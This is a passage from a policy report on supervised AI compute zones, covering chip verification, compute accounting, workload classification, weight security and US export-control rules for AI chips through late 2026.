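Limiting the connections between chips can also restrict what they can do. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links between them but a very slow link to everything else. Such a group could answer users' questions but could not efficiently join a large training run. A full exchange of updates for a model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, comes to 200 gigabytes, while a thousand-word answer takes about six kilobytes. An authority would not need to see the tenant's code, but it would need physical access to confirm the wiring.

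Scher and Thiergart think that slowing network links would take only minor changes to existing technology. The April review is less optimistic. It describes limits on cluster size as near-term but limits built into chips as speculative, and it reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections. A zone built for training cannot slow the links inside its main cluster, but the method suits a hall reserved for inference.

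### Counting operations

Once the job is running, the operator can estimate how much computing the tenant has used, a practice Heim and colleagues call compute accounting. The simplest estimate uses billing records and multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the rental period and an assumed rate of use. The operator can replace the assumed rate with measurements of how busy the chips were.

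Suppose a tenant rents 10,000 chips for 90 days, each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the tenant uses 40 per cent of that capacity:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (90 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer then has to assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. If all the tenant's computing went into one model, training would pass the threshold after 29 days and finish at about three times that level. The total would also exceed the threshold at a use rate of 30 per cent (2.3 × 10²⁵) or 50 per cent (3.9 × 10²⁵), but for a smaller job an error of this size could change whether the model appears to exceed it. Many chips also work faster with number formats that use fewer bits, so the register has to state which format its listed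 speed refers to.

The tenant's total of 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations could come from one large training run, a service answering millions of questions, or a climate simulation. It could also come from four equal training runs of about 7.8 × 10²⁴ each, in which case none of the four models would reach the threshold. Heim and colleagues therefore treat the total as an upper limit on any single job. A model's training compute, which the Act counts cumulatively, could exceed this limit because part of the training may have taken place elsewhere.

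The figure is even less useful to an authority for judging danger. The April review mentions a proposal to raise the EU threshold to 10²⁶, which would remove the presumption from this job even though the model would be the same. *Beyond Training* adds that a capability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in one design might take only 10²⁴ in another that reasons for longer during use. An authority therefore has to test the model to judge how dangerous it is.

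Accounting for computing use from billing records is feasible now, does not slow computation and reveals little about the tenant's work. Tenants can hardly alter these records, but the operator, who keeps them, could. An authority that doubts the operator can check the records against electricity meter readings. At the power draw that Sastry and colleagues give for standard H100 machines, 10,000 chips need about 13 megawatts, so the readings would show if chips reported as idle were in use. They would not show whether the chips were being used for training or for other heavy computing.

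A tamper-resistant counter in each chip would be more exact. The H100 already counts operations and memory traffic, but its designers intended these counters for finding faults, not for giving inspectors reliable evidence. The review cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop a secure version and another four years for enough of the new chips to reach data centres. A zone that opens before the early 2030s will probably have to operate without such counters.

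### Recognising a training run

Workload classification means trying to judge from technical traces what kind of job is running. It works because training has a recognisable, repeating pattern. Inference only runs inputs through the model, whereas training also involves working backwards to find how each weight contributed to the errors, then updating the weights. During the update, the chip mostly waits for its memory, so its power use briefly drops.

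Earlier tests relied on cooperative users. Heim and colleagues describe a classifier that told apart AI jobs of ten designs with 95 per cent accuracy, using data from over 3,000 jobs at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They warn that researchers ran most of the labelled jobs in such studies themselves, on a few kinds of equipment, and that a 5 per cent error rate may be too high in practice. If a site ran 1,000 large jobs a year, including 20 training runs that the tenant had to report, a classifier that was wrong about 5 per cent of each group would catch 19 of the 20 and wrongly flag 49 other jobs. Nearly three in four of its alarms would be false.

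According to the April 2026 review, nobody had systematically tested classifiers against tenants who disguise their work. Two studies have since done so on real chips. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used readings that the chip already reports, such as power and temperature. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used a probe clamped around the power cables of an Nvidia H200.

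| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | The chip's own readings, once a second | Current in the power cables, 10 million samples a second |
| Material | Over 1,400 records, more than 100 hours | 1,610 recordings of five seconds |
| Disguised training, when the disguise was new to the classifier | 98.2% average accuracy over 20 types of disguise; 42.6% on the hardest | At least 99% detected for three types; 48–88% for the hardest |
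| Whom the authority must trust | The operator, whose software reports the readings | Whoever controls the probe |

Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI computing with 97 per cent accuracy when the work was undisguised, even for models that were not in its training data. An extra rule raised detection of the hardest disguise to at least 98 per cent. They designed the rule for that disguise, so the range of 48 to 88 per cent better indicates how well the method would detect an unexpected one. Disguise also made training between 28 and 69 per cent slower than openly training the whole model. A tenant hiding its training therefore needs more chips or more time, which makes it easier to detect by other means.

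Neither method slows the chip noticeably. Rahman and Tajdari mention an alternative that reads much more detailed counters and identifies inference jobs 87 to 93 per cent of the time, but it adds 12 to 53 times the original running time, which no operator would accept for continuous monitoring. The power probe's drawback is that somebody has to install it, protect it and probably remain on site.

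These experiments are still far from the conditions in a zone. Gargiulo and Kulp used one chip, models of 4 to 21 billion weights, and recordings that always contained at least one complete weight update. A frontier run involves many thousands of chips, and its updates may be further apart. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) measures delays in small test calculations, for cases where neither the chip nor the machine around it can be trusted. These measurements show patterns of use but do not yet identify a particular job. Even a perfect classifier could tell an authority only that a tenant was training, not whether it was training a weather model or something dangerous. Baker and colleagues therefore treat classification as a supplement to stronger checks.

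### Records and inspections

Logs help an authority reconstruct events after an incident and identify who was responsible for a job. Providers already keep records of customers, machines and network traffic, and Heim and colleagues rate record keeping as highly feasible. Retaining logs for years creates a privacy risk, since they show when and how much a company trains. They are also of little use if nobody outside sees them. IAPS notes that OpenAI suffered a significant breach in 2023 and did not notify the authorities because it judged that the attacker had acted alone. A zone could make reporting such breaches a condition of entry.

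A stronger kind of log would let an authority check what the tenant claims to have trained. The tenant saves copies of the weights at intervals and records which data it used. A verifier later repeats a few randomly chosen stretches of the training on separate machines and checks whether the resulting weights are approximately the same. This could expose a false declaration that could not be detected from billing records. However, it places the tenant's most valuable secrets, its weights, data and code, on the verifier's machines, and repeating the training uses extra computing. The April review lists the method among those that still need research.

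Inspection needs the least new technology. According to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), inspectors could compare chip identifiers with the declared inventory, add up the site's computing power, examine seals, or stay on site permanently. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of Scher and Thiergart's work cites the START nuclear treaty as a possible model because its inspectors visited declared sites and counted specific items.

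Random sampling reduces the number of chips inspectors have to check. If 100 of a site's 10,000 chips are missing or altered, a check of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. If only ten are missing or altered, inspectors have to check about 2,600 for the same chance. Inspection is therefore likely to reveal the loss of a useful cluster but can easily miss the loss of a few machines.

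*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) roughly estimates that inspecting the most advanced chips would cost about as much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) or less, and in any case under ten times as much. Secrecy may be a greater obstacle than money. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared for their trade secrets. The paper proposes limiting inspections to the largest clusters, which would suit a zone because it concentrates large clusters anyway.

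### Taking the weights out

When training ends, the authority has to decide whether the model may leave the zone. Scher and Thiergart see promise in keeping the weights in a well-guarded data centre and monitoring their use there. IAPS notes that the size of the files helps, because nobody can memorise several terabytes and a large transfer is hard to hide. An upload limit therefore protects weights much better than it protects ideas or short pieces of code.

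The limit also leaves enough capacity to serve customers. A link of 10 megabits a second would take more than two weeks to transfer a two-terabyte model, but it can carry about 200 answers of a thousand words each every second. A larger service, or one that produces video, needs a faster link, which reduces this protection. Operators can set such limits with ordinary network equipment, though they also slow backups and legitimate transfers. The authority has to trust the people who control the network settings, or install a limit that they cannot change alone.

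Keeping the weights inside also requires someone to monitor how customers use the model. *Beyond Training* finds that 15 of 20 controls for this stage build on commercial technology already in use, but it rates none of them as adequate against a capable state that runs the service itself. This limitation is serious where the operator belongs to the host government.

The protection the weights need depends on who might try to steal them. RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights defines five security levels according to which attackers a site should be able to stop.

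| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | The most capable state hackers, in their routine operations |
| SL5 | The most capable state hackers, in operations to which they give top priority |

Heim and colleagues judged in 2024 that a careful provider and a careful customer could together withstand most opportunistic attackers, but almost certainly not a state's hackers. This level of protection corresponds roughly to SL2. IAPS finds that there is no security standard specifically for AI data centres, so an operator that wants to reach SL4 has no agreed list of measures to follow and no certificate to prove that it has reached that level.

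*Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, examines where the most widely used standards would fall short in a single-owner data centre that trains frontier models. Most of the standards place checks at the edge of the network, but nearly all the traffic in a training cluster flows between chips, too fast for inspection equipment. Administrators start machines and update their built-in software over a separate management network, and an intruder there could reach the whole cluster. A handful of companies supply the specialised hardware, so buyers have little power to demand better security. The standards also give too little protection to the saved copies of a half-trained model, and outside classified sites they rarely require shielding to contain the electrical and radio signals that equipment gives off.

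Responding to an attack is also a problem, because an operator that stops a run to investigate loses computing time. At IFP's figure of $11,250 per chip per year, pausing 10,000 chips for a day costs about $310,000. That is small compared with the value of a frontier model, but an operator that receives several false alarms a week might start to ignore alarms.

The foundation would build on the existing standards by adding AI-specific requirements to the strictest set of federal controls. It would also treat the storage for saved weights and the management network as the most sensitive parts of the site, and prepare responses to theft and sabotage. IAPS would start with current best practice and tighten the rules in stages until they cover state attackers. Both approaches would suit a zone because its authority could write the requirements into the entry conditions before construction. IAPS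 notes that adding security later costs more and is sometimes impossible. Until such a standard exists, IFP's entry conditions cannot guarantee SL4.

### A site built for inspection

Scher and Thiergart recommend that AI data centres do no other heavy computing and have no military site next to them. They rate this as highly feasible, with a lead time of one to two years. The restriction on other computing makes it easier to account for how the chips are used. If every chip is used for AI, inspectors can ask the operator to match every hour of chip time to a declared job. At a mixed site, they also have to verify engineering simulations and scientific models, each with its own pattern of power use. At a site with 100,000 chips, an unexplained tenth of the computing is equivalent to 10,000 chips, which could perform the 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations of the earlier example in 90 days.

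Access to a data centre is easier to negotiate if the site is far from military facilities. A host with radar or weapons nearby has a good reason to restrict visitors, cameras and measuring instruments, and inspectors cannot tell whether the host is protecting the base or hiding something in the data centre. Refusing access to a purely civilian site is more suspicious.

The Defense Department would run IFP's pilot cluster. This may be the quickest way to protect weights from spies, but few armed forces would let foreign inspectors into a cluster they run. A government that hopes to open its zone to international inspection one day would do better to guard it with civilian staff and keep military tenants elsewhere.

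### When the inspector is a rival state

A national regulator can usually trust the chips in a domestic data centre and can fine a company that lies. An inspector from a rival state can do neither, and may suspect that the host has altered the chips. The host may in turn suspect that the inspector's instruments are meant to steal models. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes the ideal scheme as one that demonstrates compliance while keeping both sides' most important secrets secure.

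Baker and colleagues describe what this would require. The two states would agree on simple, published sensor designs and take random samples apart to look for hidden functions. They would repeat parts of a training run on a small computing cluster that both could trust. The inspecting state would supply and guard the machines, while the host would control the room around them and ensure that little information beyond the verdict left it. Host staff would accompany inspectors throughout their visits, as in nuclear arms control.

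Their paper describes six ways to check a rival's compliance: security features in the chips, devices that record traffic between chips, physical sensors, protected channels for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary espionage. Each could in principle work independently, so a cheat would have to defeat all six. The proposal is mainly theoretical so far, based on published research and 18 expert interviews. In one pilot, Britain's AI Security Institute worked with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, using the protected-computing features of existing chips to run safety tests without exposing confidential material. However, the partners were cooperating, and comparable security features have a poor record against determined attackers. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions in 2024.

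The methods that rely on people are the closest to ready. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 names 287 contributors, and a government hiding a project of that size would have to keep them all quiet. Nobody knows how reliable these methods are, since a state can select and watch a smaller group, and Baker and colleagues expect automation to reduce the number of people involved. The technical methods need far more equipment. One sensor for every chip would mean millions of devices worldwide, and one for every rack would be cheaper but less precise.

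Politics can also prevent technically easy inspections. In a June proposal, Uppsala University (2026) observes that states tend not to demand a special inspection when the suspected violator has a powerful protector. It recommends that unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically, without a formal accusation. The trigger would have to produce far fewer false alarms than a classifier with a 5 per cent error rate, or the host would soon have grounds to call the visits harassment.

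Even flawless monitoring of a zone would not show a rival what is happening with chips elsewhere in the country. The draft treaty by Scher and his colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would therefore move nearly all AI chips into monitored facilities. According to the draft, this should be straightforward to verify for large data centres, since intelligence agencies probably know where they are. National authorities would do much of the work on smaller ones, under international coordination. A state that opens only one zone to inspection can show how it uses the chips there, but a rival would still have to rely on chip registries and its own intelligence for the rest.

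## Legal texts: export licences as access rules

The binding rules on chips for a zone outside the United States are largely American. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control office of the US Commerce Department, claims authority over advanced AI chips even when a Taiwanese factory makes them, because they are made with American technology. Its rules cover exports, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers between parties within a country. A host state cannot waive these rules, but it can add its own. Malaysia, for example, announced duties to disclose chip imports and power use in November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA (2026).

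Operators can learn from published rules which shipments need permission, but not how often officials grant it or what they ask for privately in return. The few approvals that Washington has announced therefore matter as much as the regulations.

### Licences, exceptions, groups and lists

A licence permits a particular transaction. The exporter tells BIS what it wants to ship, who will receive the goods and who will use them. According to the instructions on CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces the regulations, an exporter of AI chips also states their total processing performance (TPP), the export rules' measure of chip speed, and the combined TPP of all the chips in the order. BIS can approve the application, approve it with conditions, or refuse it. The regulations also set out how officials should treat each kind of application. Under a "presumption of denial" the applicant should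 expect a refusal, while "case-by-case review" leaves the outcome open.

A licence exception lets an exporter ship goods without a licence, or applying for one, if the transaction meets preset conditions. The most important exception for the Gulf is Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), which covers many military and dual-use goods. The law firm Morgan Lewis's briefing *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that parties using STA must still certify, notify and keep records.

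BIS also sorts countries into groups, each with a letter and a number. Group D:5 contains the countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Group A:5 gets the most generous licence exceptions, as Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) explains. BIS created group D:4 for missile technology controls but later used it to decide who needed a licence for AI chips. In October 2023 BIS extended its chip controls from China to several other countries, among them the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Bahrain. It had seen Chinese companies obtain restricted goods through third countries, according to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023).

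An approved entity is a company or agency that BIS names in the regulations as a permitted recipient. This kind of approval is the legal form closest to a zone because it can apply to one operator within a territory, whereas a country group covers the whole territory.

### The scheme that vetted the site

In 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created an authorisation for data centres that came closer to a rulebook for compute zones than anything else in American export law. *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* let operators in countries where chip exports required a licence ask BIS to vet them in advance. Once BIS approved an operator, suppliers could ship to it without a new licence for each shipment.

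The conditions concerned the site and the people who ran it. The regulations as they stood in August 2026, reproduced by CustomsMobile, required an operator to have a credible plan for physical, cyber and personnel security, or a record of having met such standards. It also had to comply with American export law and respect human rights. The company, its parents and subsidiaries, and their staff in their professional roles had to be free of ties to the military and intelligence users that the export rules restrict. A well-guarded zone could in principle have qualified on its own merits, even in an otherwise doubtful country.

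BIS issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world, and to export the weights of unpublished models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). Eighteen countries, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, had a special exception. Export Compliance Daily reported that a buyer outside the D:5 countries could also receive up to 26.9 million TPP of chips a year without a licence. That is about 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

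The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but exporters had until 15 May, 120 days after its publication on 15 January, to comply. Some security requirements for data centres would not have applied until January 2026, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) mentions protests from industry and American allies and partners.

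*BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a law firm's blog post in the National Law Review, criticises BIS for having no replacement ready. The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, so anyone planning a data centre abroad faced a detailed framework that the government had publicly disowned. In July 2026 the head of BIS told Congress that the administration no longer intended to replace it and would write other rules instead, according to Morgan Lewis.

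### January 2026: better terms in China than in a foreign zone

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved applications to export Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. To qualify, chips must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

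Several licence conditions would also work as entry rules for a compute zone. The buyer has to describe its physical security, screen its customers and limit how it rents out the chips. The applicant must list remote users from eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. An independent American laboratory has to test samples from each shipment to confirm that the chips are no faster than declared. Other conditions protect American buyers. Exports must not delay any American order, and China and Macau together may be shipped no more than half as many chips of a given model as customers in the United States. A buyer that meets every security requirement could therefore still go without chips because of American demand.

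The relaxation applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. If a Chinese company wants the same chips for a data centre in another country, BIS still applies a presumption of denial. A Chinese developer may get H200s for Shenzhen but should expect a refusal for Abu Dhabi, even if the Abu Dhabi site has foreign inspectors and the Shenzhen site has none. This is a serious obstacle to drawing Chinese developers into a supervised zone, because American law does not count the supervision in their favour.

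BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, confirmed that the licence requirement depends on where a company or its ultimate parent is headquartered, regardless of where the company operates. BIS said this requirement dates from November 2023. According to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau* (2026), genuine data centre operators could keep using and servicing the chips they had, but only "until further notice".

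### July 2026: a list for the Emirates

On 10 July 2026 BIS moved the UAE from Groups D:3 (chemical and biological weapons) and D:4 to A:5. This alone would have ended the licence requirement for most chips, because BIS was enforcing it only for countries in certain D groups that were not also in A:5 or A:6, and for companies from D:5 countries and Macau. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, published in the Federal Register, therefore keeps the requirement for the UAE and exempts a shipment only if the recipient and all end users are on a new list.

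| Approved recipients | AI chips without a licence | STA for other goods | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | Excludes state-owned companies and contractors |
| G42 and Core42 | Yes | No | Expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, X.AI and their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | No expiry date |

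Other companies can ask to join the list, and the Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide. MGX, an Emirati company, is not on it, but BIS promises to look favourably on licence applications that involve MGX.

G42 is the Emirati AI group behind much of the country's computing, and Core42 is its cloud business. Their approval lasts 270 days, and they have to apply again if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027. Morgan Lewis notes that the rule does not define becoming a U.S. company. The change could require a new headquarters, a new owner or only a new place of registration, and each would have different consequences for a host state that wants a national champion to run its zone.

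It is less clear what happened to the security conditions in earlier licences. Squire Patton Boggs correctly points out, in response to press reports, that the rule did not make chips and military goods licence-free for the UAE as a whole, because BIS still has to approve each recipient by name. But an approved company receives its chips without a licence, and the licence was where BIS could impose conditions on a particular site.

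The published rule sets no site-security conditions for the listed companies, so it requires no particular guards, network controls or inspections for new chips. BIS may have agreed such terms privately, or the two governments may have done so in their 2025 framework on AI. The rule neither repeals nor renews the site-security conditions in earlier licences, and it does not release chips that arrived under those licences from their terms. Morgan Lewis expects the compliance systems that Emirati companies built for earlier authorisations to shape what Washington expects of others, though such expectations would be easier to ignore than licence conditions. The general bans on dangerous end uses and users still apply to every listed company.

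BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) gives mostly diplomatic reasons for the change. The UAE is a Major Defense Partner, it supported the American military operation Epic Fury, and it reaffirmed a promise to match its AI investments with investments in the United States. BIS also cites the country's commitment to prevent misuse of American technology and, in the rule itself, keeps an export control officer there. A state that gains access largely through its foreign policy can lose it over foreign policy too, even if its data centre operators follow the rules.

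### November 2026: renting counts as access

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could apparently rent them in another country. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that providing computing capacity fell outside its rules, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips, partly to serve this demand.

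BIS (2026) announced a rule against the practice on 15 November, and it took effect four days later. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies from Macau or a D:5 country. A company counts as being from one of these places if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered there. The control also covers indirect customers. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that these include customers who train or provide models for a restricted company.

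The rule also applies after chips are delivered. An operator that later takes on restricted tenants above the threshold needs authorisation for the change of use, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The supplier must warn the operator of this and keep records of how the operator checks its customers' owners. According to Katten, BIS presumes a supplier knows of a forbidden use if the data centre refuses to provide the information. This makes customer screening, which a zone operator might otherwise treat as an internal matter, a condition of getting hardware.

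Data centres that already served restricted companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) finds it unclear which existing arrangements qualify for the 90 days, and warns that current contracts may not give operators the right to demand information about their customers' customers. Shipments already on their way had 30 days to arrive. Commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products, are exempt.

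A separate part of the rule requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the customers are. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if monthly reports are filed, but the law firms disagree about who must file them. Morrison Foerster says it is whoever exports or transfers the chips, whereas Katten says it is the recipient. An American operator in Malaysia would be wise to specify who files in its purchase contract. The Commerce Department can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser, according to Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access and Imposes Steeper Requirements* (2026).

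Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (1 December 2026) confirms that the UAE keeps its licence requirement and its list of approved recipients. The November rule also formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights and the Data Center Validated End User scheme. American chip rules now restrict more tightly who may own and use a foreign cluster, but they do not limit what an acceptable tenant trains, so a host state that wants to control that too must write its own rules.

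The rule may not last in its present form. BIS is taking public comments until 19 January 2027. WilmerHale doubts that existing law clearly allows BIS to regulate a rental service, and notes that BIS had supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the drafting, which WilmerHale reads as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule. BIS also maintains that the 2023 rules already prohibited such rentals, which would mean that operators who relied on its advice were breaking the law while they built. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments contestable.

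### What 12 million TPP amounts to

TPP multiplies the number of operations a chip performs each second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. The threshold is therefore

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100 chips.

At the power draw that Sastry and colleagues give for H100 machines, these chips need about one megawatt before cooling, a two-hundredth of the capacity with which each European zone would start. If a tenant keeps 40 per cent of the capacity busy for a year, the chips perform

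758 × 9.895 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 31,536,000 seconds ≈ 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations.

This total is just below the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ and about a tenth of the 10²⁶ in the AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights. The chip works twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which leaves its TPP unchanged but raises the year's total to about 1.9 × 10²⁵. A developer could train a substantial model below the threshold, but not a frontier model within a useful time.

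The threshold measures capacity rather than the amount of work done. A restricted company that rents 10,000 H100s for 90 days performs about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations, and its supplier or operator needs a licence. One that rents 757 for four years performs more operations, about 3.8 × 10²⁵, but stays below the threshold. The second company gets its model much later, and that delay may be all the American government wants.

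Splitting the work between data centres is a more practical way around the rule. "Linked" data centres, which share resources or balance work between them, count as one, but a company could rent 7,000 chips by taking 700 from each of ten unconnected operators. If it ran one service across all ten sites, BIS might consider them linked, though the operators might not know about each other. It is also unclear whether chips used by different restricted tenants at one site are counted together. Katten describes the threshold as applying to computing for "a" restricted company, while Morrison Foerster refers to "companies". Two unrelated Chinese tenants with 500 chips each would exceed it only on Morrison Foerster's reading, so a cautious operator would add them together.

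### Qatar's approval and the president's threat

A few days after the rule took effect, Washington approved one of its largest chip exports to the Gulf. On 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department announced that Qatar could receive 300,000 advanced chips, according to WSJ's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026). Up to 200,000 are for American-owned data centres in Qatar, and the rest go to QAI, the state's AI company. In 2025, the United States had allowed Saudi Arabia and the UAE up to 35,000 chips each. On 30 November, Nvidia said its partners planned to use more than 200,000 of its chips in Israel by 2030.

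The approval and the November rule are consistent, because Washington will supply very large clusters to governments it trusts while closely monitoring the tenants. If QAI receives 100,000 chips at least as fast as the H100, renting only 1 per cent of them to Chinese companies would exceed the threshold. A Gulf zone can therefore have a great deal of hardware as long as it turns away some potential customers.

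Donald Trump's threat that month to restrict American companies that operate data centres abroad is harder to reconcile with the approval. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer finds it unclear how his comments might become policy. If he carried out the threat, he would penalise the operators that his own export rules favour. Up to two thirds of Qatar's chips are for American-owned sites, American companies have the broadest approvals in the UAE, and only they are exempt from the new licence requirement in South-East Asia and Brazil. Essaid (2026), in *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity*, suggests that the uncertainty could give Gulf technology companies an edge. They might win tenants if American rivals withdrew, but they would still need Washington's permission to buy chips.

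### Eleven changes in under three years

BIS also made several smaller changes in this period. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) created an exception for certain computing goods, and *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) revised the controls on advanced computing and chip-making equipment. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) made chip factories presume that certain advanced chips need a licence unless they can show otherwise, and BIS (2026) followed it with a further notice in April 2026. Together with the main rules, these bring the total to at least eleven changes or official policy statements since the start of 2024.

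| Date | Change | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | New exception for certain computing goods | Later rules have amended the surrounding controls |
| 2024 | Vetting scheme for data centres | Repealed |
| December 2024 | Revised controls on computing and chip-making | Later rules have amended the surrounding controls |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule | Mostly repealed, never enforced |
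| January 2025 | Duties for chip factories | Narrower since November 2026 |
| May 2025 | Decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule | Overtaken by the repeal |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for H200-class exports to China | No announced repeal |
| April 2026 | Notice on the factory rule | Part of a regime that has since changed |
| May 2026 | Guidance on companies from D:5 countries and Macau | Extended to rented computing |
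| July 2026 | List of approved recipients in the UAE | In force, with G42 and Core42 due to expire in April 2027 |
| November 2026 | Remote-access rule | In force, open for comment |

That is about one change every three months. The changes were not equally important to a data centre, and some made access easier. But an operator that began planning a foreign site in late 2024, when the vetting scheme was new, would have seen BIS extend the scheme, stop enforcing the rule that extended it, and then abolish the scheme. Many large projects wait at least that long for a grid connection.

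When BIS created the vetting scheme, it explained that AI changes quickly and that frequent updates keep the controls targeted. A fixed performance limit would soon block ordinary chips or, if set high enough to last, allow dangerous ones in the meantime. Buyers adapt too. BIS issued the 2023 rule in response to purchases through third countries and the 2026 rule in response to rentals, which a long-term guarantee would have protected. Flexible rules also let the US government offer the prospect of chips in exchange for investment and military support, and a permanent promise would give up that leverage at once. Congress has made quick changes easy by exempting BIS from the usual duty to publish a draft and invite comments before a rule takes effect.

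These reasons explain why a limit would change with the technology much better than they explain why the US government abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025. Chips had changed little since the rule was issued that January, but a new president had taken office. An operator can prepare for technical updates by following Nvidia's plans, but it has no comparable way to predict an election or a military alliance.

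### A 20-year site with four-year chips

The buildings, power plant and cables of a large zone might last 20 years. If chips last four years, as IFP assumes, the operator has to replace all of them four times in that period. Each replacement needs the American government's permission under whatever rules then apply. No American rule guarantees supply for anything close to 20 years, and the local operators in the UAE have an assurance of 270 days.

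Two patterns have changed less than the rules. Since 2023 BIS has maintained that companies headquartered in China need a licence for advanced chips wherever they operate, even as it relaxed controls on exports to China itself. A zone without such tenants would have avoided much of the disruption of November 2026, though not the new licence requirement in the five countries. BIS has also treated American operators better than local ones, but the president's threat makes that a less reliable basis for a 20-year plan than it was in the summer.

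BIS has so far let operators keep using chips already on site, and relies mainly on the threat of blocking future deliveries. An operator that loses its supply can therefore run its existing cluster for a few more years, though its hardware will fall further behind. Losing a tenant is the more immediate danger. At IFP's prices, it costs the operator $9.4 million a month if 10,000 H100s stand idle because their user needs a licence.

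The host's institutions offer little protection against this kind of instability. Singapore has strong courts and an efficient administration, yet it came under the new licence requirement in the same rule as Indonesia and Brazil. The UAE gained its approvals during a regional conflict. Both decisions depended on how Washington judged the risk of misuse and the value of the relationship. A zone authority can influence only the judgment about misuse, by keeping good records of its chips and customers.

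A prudent host would therefore plan its land and power for 20 years and its chips for one generation at a time. It would avoid borrowing against deliveries that BIS has not approved, and would reserve the right in every lease to learn who owns the tenant and to end the contract if the law changes. It could also build the power plant in stages, so that a refused shipment would leave it with unused land rather than a gigawatt of idle generating capacity. These precautions limit the loss from a change in American policy, but they make the zone slower to build and its leases less attractive, which removes part of the advantage the zone was meant to offer.

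## Statistical studies of ordinary economic zones

American export policy can ruin a zone even if its host does everything right. Economists have studied whether a zone can succeed when its host makes many mistakes, but their data come from factories and offices rather than data centres.

The spread of zones since the 1970s is weak evidence that they work, because governments copy each other's zones before anyone knows the results. UNCTAD's *Global competition for investment prompts a surge in special economic zones* puts the number of zones worldwide at nearly 5,400. China had 2,543 in 2019, according to the trade publication Just Style, or 47 per cent of that total, so much of what economists know about zones is about China.

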